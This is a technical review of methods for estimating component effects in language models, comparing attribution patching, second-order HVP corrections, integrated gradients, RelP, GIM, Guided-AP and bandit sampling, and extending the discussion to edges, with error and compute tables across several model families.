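Integrated gradients is an older method that uses the same path but no second derivatives. It calculates the gradient at several points between the clean and reference activations and multiplies their average by δ. With enough points, this gives the true effect, because a function's total change equals its average slope times the distance. For the sigmoid, the methods compare as follows:

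| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.020 |
| HVP, one step | −0.098 |
| HVP, 2 steps | −1.089 |
| HVP, 5 steps | −0.920 |
| HVP, 10 steps | −0.888 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 midpoints | −0.881 |
| Activation patching | −0.878 |

With two steps, the estimate overshoots and gives a fall of more than 1, which is impossible for a weight. The estimate is within about 1% of the true value when ten steps are used.

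The score also does not reliably distinguish dangerous saturation from harmless saturation. For a sigmoid with attention weight p, it equals |δ| × |1 − 2p| / 2, which is about half the step whenever p is close to 0 or 1. A patch from 6 to 14 therefore gets the same score of 4 as the patch from 6 to −2, even though the patch to 14 changes the weight by only 0.002. A patch from 10 to −2 gets a score of 6, but one correction recovers less than half a percent of the true change. The QK fix is a better remedy for queries and keys because it calculates the new attention weights exactly.

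### Errors on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with a name, a fact or a year. One year prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be greater than 32. The reference prompts swapped names in the name task and replaced one token with a random one in the other two tasks. The metric was the log probability of the correct token.

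Their main measure, top-5 error, is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. They patch the heads' outputs. The HVP columns show results for one step and for five steps.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | HVP, 1 step | HVP, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
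| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
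| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The correction works well for names in most models. The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the patch being too large for a second-order expansion, much like the overshoot in the sigmoid example. Taking five steps brings the error back below that of attribution patching.

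That explanation doesn't account for the 17% or 18% that remains. Integrated gradients doesn't rely on a Taylor expansion, so its error should approach zero as the number of points grows, but on this task it was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Either the metric changes very sharply somewhere between the integration points, or the estimates and the measured true effects differ for a reason unrelated to the approximation, such as numerical precision or a mismatch in what the two calculations patch. The same question applies to facts, where five HVP steps and ten points of integrated gradients leave almost identical errors. Until it is answered, it is hard to say how much of the remaining error a better approximation could remove.

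These errors affect the ranking. On the facts task, the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest included 31% of the true top five in Pythia-410M, 47% in Gemma-2-2B and 46% in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher would have to verify heads ranked well below fifth to find the rest.

Better estimates improved the top of the ranking in some cases. On the years task in GPT-2, five HVP steps raised the share of the true top five that appeared in the estimated top five from 70% to 83%. On the names task, attribution patching ranked GPT-2's head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) 27th instead of 7th. A single correction moved it up to 12th and raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, compared with a true effect of 0.765. Its reliability score of 1.32 would have marked the estimate as doubtful. With the correction, the estimated top 20 contained the same heads as the true top 20.

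The overall order hardly changed. Kendall's τ went from 0.568 to 0.567 for names in GPT-2 and from 0.719 to 0.734 for facts in Gemma-2-2B. For names in Pythia-410M, one correction pushed some of the most important heads out of the top five.

### Does most of the error arise downstream?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to a patch, so methods that correct only the non-linearity next to the patched component cannot remove it. They class AtP\* as one of these methods. Such corrections cannot help with the head outputs in the table, because a head's output reaches the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, which leaves no local non-linearity to correct. The QK fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys, which these tests did not patch.

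Their evidence for neurons is weaker. They compared the metric's curvature with respect to a neuron's input to the curvature of the neuron's activation function alone. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors of more than 750%.

But this comparison leaves out a factor. If z is the neuron's input, y = h(z) its output and g the gradient of the metric with respect to y, the chain rule gives

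curvature with respect to z = g · h″(z) + (dg/dy) · h′(z)²

The local part is g · h″(z), while the comparison uses h″(z) alone. Since g varies widely between neurons, the two curvatures could be uncorrelated even if the local part accounted for nearly everything.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the local part does account for most of the error in neurons. Estimating from a neuron's output instead of its input, as Kramár and colleagues do, leaves the true effect unchanged but skips the activation function. The median errors were:

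| Model | Neuron inputs | Neuron inputs with HVP | Neuron outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

Switching from inputs to outputs removed 82% to 88% of the error without extra computation, more than the HVP correction did. The number of measurements differs between inputs and outputs for the smaller model but is the same for the larger one. Applying the HVP correction to the output estimates reduced their error by only 2% to 7%.

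Zhang and Wang do include AtP\* in a smaller comparison in an appendix, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M. The error on attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with HVP. They had to write their own version of AtP\*, and it seems to differ from the published method. They describe it as linearising the softmax in the backward pass and suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes. In the published method, the QK fix recomputes the softmax instead, and GradDrop removes one layer's gradient at a time, whatever the patch does there. Zhang and Wang also list AtP\* as needing the same compute as attribution patching, although GradDrop requires many more backward passes. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the original AtP\* would do.

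### What a correction costs

An HVP correction for a single node takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the node takes just one forward pass. If each backward pass again counts as two forward passes, the totals for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt pair are:

| Method | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, all heads together | 4 |
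| HVP, all heads together | about 11 |
| Activation patching, one head at a time | 1,024 |
| HVP, one head at a time | 5,120 |
| HVP with 5 steps, one head at a time | 25,600 |
| Integrated gradients with 10 steps, one head at a time | 30,720 |

The second row uses the running times that Zhang and Wang measured on smaller models, where HVP took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

Activation patching measures a single head's effect exactly, with less computation than integrated gradients or HVP would need to approximate it, so it never makes sense to use either of them for a single head. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for models of this size because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head would take a thirtieth of that, or about 20 GPU-hours. Their HVP runs on the larger models took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours, and they still had to patch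 the heads to find out how accurate the corrections were.

In an appendix, they answer that HVP can process all heads together. The software calculates one Hessian-vector product for all the changes at once, then reads off each head's part. This would indeed make the correction cheap, but it doesn't calculate the same quantity. For node i, the result is

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ_(j ≠ i) δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first term is the correction for patching node i alone. The sum contains node i's interactions with every other node, which are not part of the effect of a single patch.

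A product of two nodes shows the problem. Let M = u × v, with both nodes equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the reference prompt. Patching u alone raises M from 1 to 2, and attribution patching correctly estimates this effect as 1. The second derivative with respect to u is zero, so the correction should also be zero. But computing the correction for both nodes at once adds half of their interaction to the estimate for u, which raises it to 1.5, 50% too large.

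In one of their own methods, Zhang and colleagues remove the interactions with random signs, a standard technique. They multiply each node's change by a random +1 or −1 before calculating the Hessian-vector product, multiply each node's part of the result by the same sign, and average over several draws. Each interaction is then as likely to be added as subtracted, so it averages out. With R draws, the variance of the result is the sum of the squared interactions divided by R, so a node with many strong interactions needs many draws. Each draw still covers all nodes with one Hessian-vector product.

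It isn't clear which version produced the accuracy results for the larger models. Each task used at most 200 prompts, so two backward passes per prompt would total at most 400. Even in the shortest run, which took 2.4 hours, each pass would then have taken more than 20 seconds, which is very slow for one-sentence prompts. Correcting heads one at a time would explain the long runs better.

Even if the lower-compute version were just as accurate, it might not reduce the compute needed on a small model. Finding the top 20 heads for names in GPT-2 took 31 forward passes with attribution patching. With HVP it would also take about 31, with about 11 for the screen and 20 for verification. The correction is more useful when an important node is ranked hundreds of places too low.

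### Using the score to choose what to check

Zhang and Wang propose a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix. The researcher runs attribution patching on all components, flags those with a high reliability score, and applies the HVP correction only to those. On GPT-2, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, using a reported 28% of the compute.

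But the reliability score is calculated from the correction. Once a node has been scored, correcting it takes a single addition, so there is no reason to leave any node uncorrected. The 28% figure can only be right if it leaves out the computation needed to score the other nodes. The appendix's estimated running times for the selective procedure have the same problem, because they add HVP computation only for the flagged connections.

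Flagging can save computation if the next step is more accurate than one HVP correction, as activation patching is, but how useful it is depends on how well the score identifies bad estimates. On 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. This threshold flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. At these rates, a researcher with 1,000 components would have to patch 400 to find about 144 bad estimates, and would miss about 18.

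The score did much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. Dividing by the estimate makes the score unstable when the estimate is close to zero, so many unimportant nodes get high scores. A high score is a weak reason to patch a node unless the correction is also large in absolute terms. The right threshold also varies. In another set of measurements on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components.

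### Changing the backward pass instead

Two other methods try to improve the estimates by changing how the backward pass treats non-linear steps, while using about as much compute as attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing a network's output among the parts that produced it. The estimate is still the change in activation multiplied by a coefficient.

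The rules treat parts of the calculation as constants. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP holds that divisor fixed. The activation functions GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP holds the gate fixed too. In models whose MLPs multiply two inputs together, RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication.

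Suppose a patch changes the input of a SiLU function from −3 to 2, an increase of 5. The output rises from −0.14 to 1.76, a change of 1.90. The slope at −3 is −0.088, so the gradient estimate is 5 × −0.088 = −0.44, which has the wrong sign. RelP uses the gate in place of the slope. The gate at −3 is 0.047, so RelP estimates 0.24, which has the right sign but is far too small. The gate equals the function's average slope between zero and the current input, so RelP is exact for a patch that sets the input of this function to zero and less accurate for others.

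Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompts in which the model completes a name. These are some of the correlations with the true effects:

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 Small | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
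| GPT-2 Large | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2-7B | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, often by a wide margin. The largest gains were for the residual stream and MLP outputs, coarse components that a researcher often has the compute to patch directly. Agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A correlation also doesn't measure how many of the most important nodes a ranking places near the top.

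RelP as tested is unlikely to help with attention saturation. The team did not use the rule that treats attention weights as constants, so gradients passed through the softmax as usual. That rule would remove queries and keys from the estimate, since they affect the output only through those weights.

The other method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) by Edin and colleagues, uses the higher softmax temperature described earlier and makes two changes that resemble RelP's. It holds the normalisation divisor fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same earlier activation.

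Their example of the halving uses an activation X = 3 that produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, with a product of 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360 because it counts the full effect through the query and again through the key, so halving it gives the right answer. But if a researcher patches only the query, the key stays at 15 and the ordinary estimate of 180 is already exact, so halving it introduces an error. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than the other.

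GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, and it does well on tests of that kind. On a benchmark that measures how well circuits of different sizes recover a model's performance, it scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients.

GIM is a worse choice than attribution patching when the next step is to patch heads one at a time. For names in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang measured a top-5 error of 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with attribution patching. GIM's five highest-ranked heads included 75% of the true top five, compared with 88% for attribution patching. For facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 24% and 46%. In the smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but that figure covers heads with effects of all sizes, and a screen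 depends mainly on the few with the largest effects.

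## How should a fixed number of exact measurements be spent?

A researcher who wants a list of the most important components should patch those with the largest estimates first and continue down the ranking until the budget runs out. A researcher who needs accurate effect sizes for all components can do better with Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues. It uses part of the budget to patch a random sample of components, then uses the results to correct the estimates for unpatched components. In their tests on single prompts, it lowered the average error by 11% to 26% in the same running time but hardly changed which components ranked highest.

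### A large estimate need not have a large error

Patching a component removes the estimation error for that component only. Suppose a researcher can afford one more measurement and has two candidates:

| Component | Estimated effect | True effect | Error that patching removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The plain rule picks A. That makes sense for confirming the largest effect, but patching B would remove thirty times as much error.

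The researcher can't know a component's error without patching it. On a single prompt, the size of the estimate is the only available guide to the size of the error, and it can be a poor one. In tests on Gemma-2-9B with 30 prompts per task, patching the neurons with the largest estimates removed 12% of the total error in a layer for completing a name, 6% for completing a fact and 35% for subject-verb agreement. The remaining error was spread over about 14,000 neurons that the budget didn't cover.

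### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Each exact measurement also shows how far off the estimate was. If many components on a prompt are off by a similar amount in the same direction, a few measured errors are enough to correct the others. For one Gemma-2-9B layer with 14,336 neurons and a budget of 256 measurements, Guided-AP works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching and sort the neurons by the absolute value of their estimates.
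2. Divide the ranking into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. Patch the pilot neurons and take the median of their errors.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Keep the exact values for all 256, and add the pilot's median error to the other 14,080 estimates.

Drawing from eight groups ensures that the pilot includes both small and large estimates, but a simple random sample worked just as well on Gemma. It matters more that the pilot doesn't come from the top of the ranking. A control experiment used the 256 neurons with the largest estimates as the pilot and shifted the estimates for the rest by the median error of those 256. Compared with no shift, this nearly doubled the average error for names and agreement, and reduced it by only 3% for facts.

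The method uses the median because a few components have very large errors. For example, if five pilot errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30, their median is 0.02 and their mean is 0.076.

| Shift added to all five estimates | Sum of the absolute errors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| Median, 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Mean, 0.076 | 0.45 |

The mean makes things worse because the single large error pulls it above the other four. The median always minimizes the sum of absolute errors for the sample. With the same pilot measurements on Gemma, the median lowered the average error for names by 17.3%, compared with 5.0% for the mean. For agreement, the reductions were 19.2% and 10.4%, and for facts they were almost equal.

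### When the pilot is worth its cost

Measurements spent on the pilot can't go to the top of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues express this trade-off as an exact identity, their Theorem 1. Write e_i for the error of component i, U for the set of components that Guided-AP leaves unmeasured, and A(c) for the total error that remains in U after a shift of c:

A(c) = Σ_(i in U) |e_i − c|

If m is the median error in U and ĉ is the median error in the pilot, then for N components

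N × (average error with the plain rule − average error with Guided-AP) = H − E − C

- H = A(0) − A(m) is the gain from the best possible shift.
- E = A(ĉ) − A(m) is the estimation cost, the part of that gain lost because the pilot's median is not exactly m.
- C is the cost of displaced verification: the error that the plain rule's measurements would have removed, minus the error that Guided-AP's measurements remove.

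For facts on Gemma, H was about 27.4% of the plain rule's error, E was 0.8% and C was 0.3%, which leaves the measured improvement of 26.2%. C was small because the pilot replaced measurements at the lower end of the verified list, where each one removes little error.

E was small because a median can be estimated from a small sample. By the theorem's bound, the median of 64 pilot errors has at least a 95% chance of falling between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all errors in the layer. With 16 pilot errors, the range widens to roughly the 16th to the 84th percentile. In the experiments, pilots of 32 or 64 did better than pilots of 16, and pilots of 128 gave no consistent further improvement.

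H depends on the model and the prompt. If half the errors in U were +0.02 and half were −0.02, no single shift would help, and the pilot would only take measurements away from verification. In Gemma, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

### Results at equal running time

The main experiments compared Guided-AP with the plain rule on three MLP layers of each model, with the plain rule allowed as many measurements as would fit in the time Guided-AP took.

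| Model | Task | Prompts | Reduction in average error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Names | 100 | 17.4% | 2.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 100 | 26.2% | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Agreement | 100 | 19.9% | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | Names | 52 | 24.0% | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | Facts | 56 | 12.3% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Agreement | 53 | 10.9% | 1.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Names | 10 | 17.3% | 6.52 |
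| Qwen3-32B | Facts | 31 | 17.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agreement | 40 | 13.7% | 3.55 |

The Gemma results are consistent across prompts, with a lower error on 96 to 98 of the 100 prompts in each task. The Qwen results are less certain because they include only prompts with complete data for all three layers, and just ten of the 100 prompts for names on Qwen3-32B had it.

Numerical precision also affects the gain. The team recalculated the final step of the true effects, from the residual stream to the logits, in higher precision and scored the same estimates against the results. The gain on Gemma fell to 10.1% for names, 23.4% for facts and 15.4% for agreement. For facts on Qwen3-32B, it fell from 17.5% to 8.2%. Most of the gain returned when the team also used higher-precision values for the pilot and the other measured neurons.

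One possible explanation is rounding in the clean metric. Every true effect on a prompt is a difference from the same clean value, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the effects equally. The pilot would detect and correct this shift even though attribution patching had not caused it. Rounding could matter here because the total error is only about 1% of the total effect and single neurons have tiny effects. The team did not run a whole model in higher precision, so it is unclear how much of the shared error comes from rounding rather than the linear approximation.

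### Measuring until the error is small enough

A researcher could set an acceptable error, rather than a number of measurements, and patch until they reach it. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many measurements the plain rule would need to reach three error targets on Gemma. As before, the error is a percentage of the total absolute effect.

| Task | Plain rule, 2% error | Plain rule, 1% error | Plain rule, 0.5% error | Guided-AP, 256 measurements |
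|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0 (0.27 s) | 2,416 (16.37 s) | 8,128 (54.16 s) | 0.94% error (2.08 s) |
| Facts | 0 (0.25 s) | 5,664 (21.84 s) | 9,904 (38.00 s) | 1.20% error (1.30 s) |
| Agreement | 0 (0.25 s) | 32 (0.43 s) | 5,472 (20.25 s) | 0.71% error (1.25 s) |

Attribution patching alone meets the 2% target on all three tasks. At the 1% target, the best method depends on the task. Guided-AP is 7.9 times faster for names, but it misses the target for facts. For agreement, the plain rule needs only 32 measurements, fewer than the 64 used by a pilot alone.

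The gap looks larger on Qwen3-32B, where the plain rule took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long to match Guided-AP's error. But the team chose these targets after seeing Guided-AP's results, which favours Guided-AP. When the true effects came from the higher-precision calculation, the ratio for agreement dropped from 5.9 to 2.6.

Finding this stopping point exactly requires patching every neuron, as does finding the number of measurements needed for verified recall. The pilot gives a rough estimate of the error, but the estimate can be badly wrong when a few components account for much of the error. In a small GPT-2 example from the same paper, four components accounted for 80% of it. A pilot of 64 neurons out of 14,336 has a 0.4% chance of including any particular one, so it would usually miss such components and underestimate the average error.

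### Comparison with derivative corrections

The same budget could instead go to Zhang and Wang's HVP correction, which uses second derivatives, or to integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in each Gemma layer and left the other estimates unchanged.

| Method | Error, names | Error, facts | Error, agreement | Seconds per layer, names |
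|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% | 0.29 |
| Plain rule | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 2.61 |
| HVP, 1 step | 1.321% | 1.758% | 1.029% | 18.69 |
| HVP, 5 steps | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.928% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.924% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 125.24 |

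Five HVP steps and eight points of integrated gradients each took longer than patching every neuron in the layer, so, as with single heads, neither method is worth using for single neurons.

The error columns are less informative about the accuracy of the derivative methods. For names, five HVP steps removed 88% as much error as the plain rule did. Total error stayed high because HVP left more than 14,000 neurons uncorrected, whereas Guided-AP adjusts every estimate. A fairer test of accuracy would use the version of HVP that processes all neurons together, with random signs to average out their interactions. The team used that version only in its experiments across prompts.

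### Why the top of the ranking barely changes

Guided-AP and the plain rule both found nearly all of the ten largest effects in each layer, so there was almost no room for improvement. Adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate also can't change their order much.

The shift also doesn't correct false negatives. In the earlier toy model, a saturated attention key had an estimated effect of 0.016 and a true effect of 1.50. A shift of 0.02 would raise the estimate to 0.036, which is still far too low for the key to be verified. Guided-AP would find this key only if the pilot included it. A researcher who wants only the top components therefore gains little from the pilot, and uses up some measurements that could have been used to check components further down the ranking.

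The pilot also serves as a weak random check for missed nodes. If none of its 64 neurons has an effect above the researcher's threshold, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/64, or 4.7%, on the share of neurons in the layer that do. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, about 670 could therefore be important.

Someone who needs all the effect sizes has more reason to use the method, especially if they plan to add them up. Random errors partly cancel in a sum, but errors in the same direction accumulate. If 14,080 estimates are each too low by 0.0001, their sum is too low by about 1.4, which could be larger than the effect of any single component.

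### Learning from earlier prompts

Attribution patching tends to misestimate the same components across prompts of one task, so measurements on some prompts can help with later prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 784. For each task, they made 1,600 measurements on 50 calibration prompts, always measuring the heads with the largest estimates, and tested the result on 100 other prompts.

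They used these measurements to choose which heads to patch on each later prompt, and separately to correct each head's average effect without any further patching. Choosing heads requires the size of the errors, while correcting an average requires their sign as well. Two invented heads show the difference:

| Head | Errors on four prompts | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
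| A | +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding 0.3 to every estimate for B corrects them without patching. No single constant corrects the estimates for A, so A is the better head to patch if the researcher wants accurate values for individual prompts. But if the researcher only wants the average over the four prompts, A needs no correction because its errors cancel.

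The score for choosing heads should therefore predict how large the error will be after any correction. If every score is within ε of the expected remaining error, patching the B heads with the highest scores leaves at most 2Bε more expected error than the best possible choice. Correcting an average helps only if the correction has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. For an average error of 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15, which is worse than making no correction.

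Learning which heads to patch gave mixed results. The table compares it with the plain rule at equal total computation, including calibration, for a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts. In these tests, the unpatched heads kept their original estimates.

| Task | Model | 16 heads patched per prompt | 128 heads patched per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen3-8B | 12% lower error | 7% lower |
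| Names | Qwen2.5-7B | 29% higher | 12% lower |
| Facts | Qwen3-8B | 20% higher | 2% lower |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 18% higher | 2% higher |
| Agreement | Qwen3-8B | 3% lower | 4% lower |
| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | 2% lower | 3% lower |

For facts, the heads with the largest estimates have most of the largest errors, so a learned ranking adds little when the budget is small. The team also tried learning the error sizes from randomised Hessian-vector products instead of patching. This lowered the error for facts by 31% and 35% with 128 heads per prompt, but it still did worse than the plain rule with 16.

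Where learned selection helped with 16 heads, it took 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to save more time than calibration took. The plain rule won every comparison at 100 prompts and 108 of 120 at 1,000 prompts, where learned selection won none. The plain rule is therefore the better choice for an analysis the size of those by Kramár and colleagues, who used sets of 100 and 120 prompt pairs. Nobody ran an analysis of 10,000 prompts, so the results for longer analyses are projections from measured times and from errors on 100 test prompts.

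For facts, correcting the averages reduced their error by 79% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Qwen3-8B, even though the calibration had measured only 18% and 13% of the heads. In the cases where correction helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the calibration had used. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as average effects, without attribution patching, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

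For names on Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think the cause is selection bias, because the calibration measures a head only on prompts where its estimate is large. Suppose attribution patching overestimates a head by 0.2 on ten of the 50 prompts and is accurate on the other forty. Its average estimate is then 0.04 too high. A calibration that measures the head only on those ten prompts subtracts 0.2 from the average, which leaves it 0.16 too low. Measuring heads at random would avoid this bias but would use more of the measurements on heads that hardly matter.

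A lower average error doesn't guarantee a better list either. In one test on names with Qwen3-8B, selection based on Hessian-vector products reduced the average error by 11% but found 97.0% of the ten largest effects, down from 99.2%.

### More components or more prompts?

The same budget can cover many components on a few prompts or a few components on many prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a component's exact effect varies strongly from one input to another. A single exact measurement is therefore a poor estimate of the component's average effect on a task.

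If a node's effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of σ, its average over m randomly chosen pairs has a standard error of σ/√m. With a σ of 0.3 and a budget of 1,200 measurements, patching 100 nodes on 12 pairs each gives a standard error of 0.087, and patching 10 nodes on 120 pairs each gives 0.027. Twelve pairs are enough to show that a node with an average effect of 0.5 matters, but too few to determine whether a node at 0.20 ranks above one at 0.15.

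The split can differ between nodes. A multi-armed bandit algorithm divides trials between uncertain options and adjusts the division as results come in. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used one to find the most important filters, the equivalent of neurons, in image-recognition networks. They measured how much removing a filter lowers a network's performance, averaged over many random sets of filters already removed.

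Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's average. At each round it samples only the filters whose interval contains the current k-th largest average, and it stops when no such filters remain, up to a chosen tolerance. For the top two of four nodes, a round might look like this:

| Node | Average effect so far | Confidence interval | Sample again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.62 | No |
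| B | 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.44 | Yes |
| C | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.38 | Yes |
| D | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | No |

The second-largest average is 0.36, so only B and C are still candidates for second place. A is safely in the top two and D is safely out, so more measurements of either would be wasted.

On a network with 2,976 filters, this reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling rule. The evidence from transformers is weaker. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) compares bandits with greedy search for choosing which units to remove from a model when the number of evaluations is limited. Of the 28 comparisons on language models that the paper highlights, 11 showed a statistically significant difference, and 6 remained significant after correction for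 multiple testing.

These experiments remove units instead of patching in activations from another prompt, so they don't show how many measurements a bandit would save in verification. A bandit could help only with many prompt pairs, because on a single pair one patch gives the exact effect and repeating it adds nothing. A researcher could patch each node on the shortlist on ten pairs, then use the remaining measurements on the nodes near the cutoff. The stopping rule would apply only to the shortlist, so it couldn't rule out false negatives among the nodes left off it.

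## Does the procedure carry over to edges and sparse features?

Researchers can use the same procedure for edges (the direct connections between components) and sparse features (directions in a model's activations that often have a recognisable meaning). But edges and features far outnumber components, and most published tests evaluate whole sets of them rather than each one individually.

### How edges multiply the candidates

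An edge connects a component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Suppose heads B and C both read what head A writes. Patching A changes its output for both heads, whereas patching the edge from A to B changes it only for B, and C still reads the clean output. B then computes a new output, later layers respond to it as usual, and the resulting change in the metric is the edge's true effect.

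Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has only 157 components when treating the token embeddings and each MLP as single components. There are so many edges because every component feeds into all later ones, and a head can receive different inputs for its query, key and value. About 64% of the edges end at a query or key, where attention saturation can make the gradient vanish. If each neuron were a separate component, there would be about 623 million edges between MLP neurons in different layers.

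### Estimating an edge

Kramár and colleagues write the estimate for an edge as a product of two terms:

estimated effect of A → B = Δr_A · g_B

The upstream term, Δr_A, is the change in A's output to the residual stream when A is patched. The downstream term, g_B, is the gradient of the metric with respect to B's input from the residual stream, counting only the influence that passes through B.

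For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and patching A changes its contribution by (−2, 1). If the downstream term is (0.1, 0.3) for B and (−0.2, 0) for C, the estimates are −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 for the edge to B and 0.4 for the edge to C.

The usual two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything needed for both terms. A model with 1,000 components needs only 1,000 upstream and 1,000 downstream vectors at each token position, but it has up to about half a million pairs to multiply. For N components in L layers, a stream of width d and a prompt of T tokens, the number of multiplications is roughly

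d · T · (1 − 1/L) · N² / 2

Doubling the number of components quadruples the work of computing these products. In Pythia-2.8B, they take more computation than calculating all the vectors, even when each MLP counts as a single component.

For edges between neurons, a researcher who treats the normalisation divisor as fixed can calculate the strength of each connection once and reuse it at every position, because it depends on weights that don't change between positions. Each estimate then takes one multiplication per position instead of d. Storage is still a problem, since GPT-2 Small would have about 11 times as many edge estimates as MLP weights. Kramár and colleagues suggest finding only the largest estimates, or those above a threshold.

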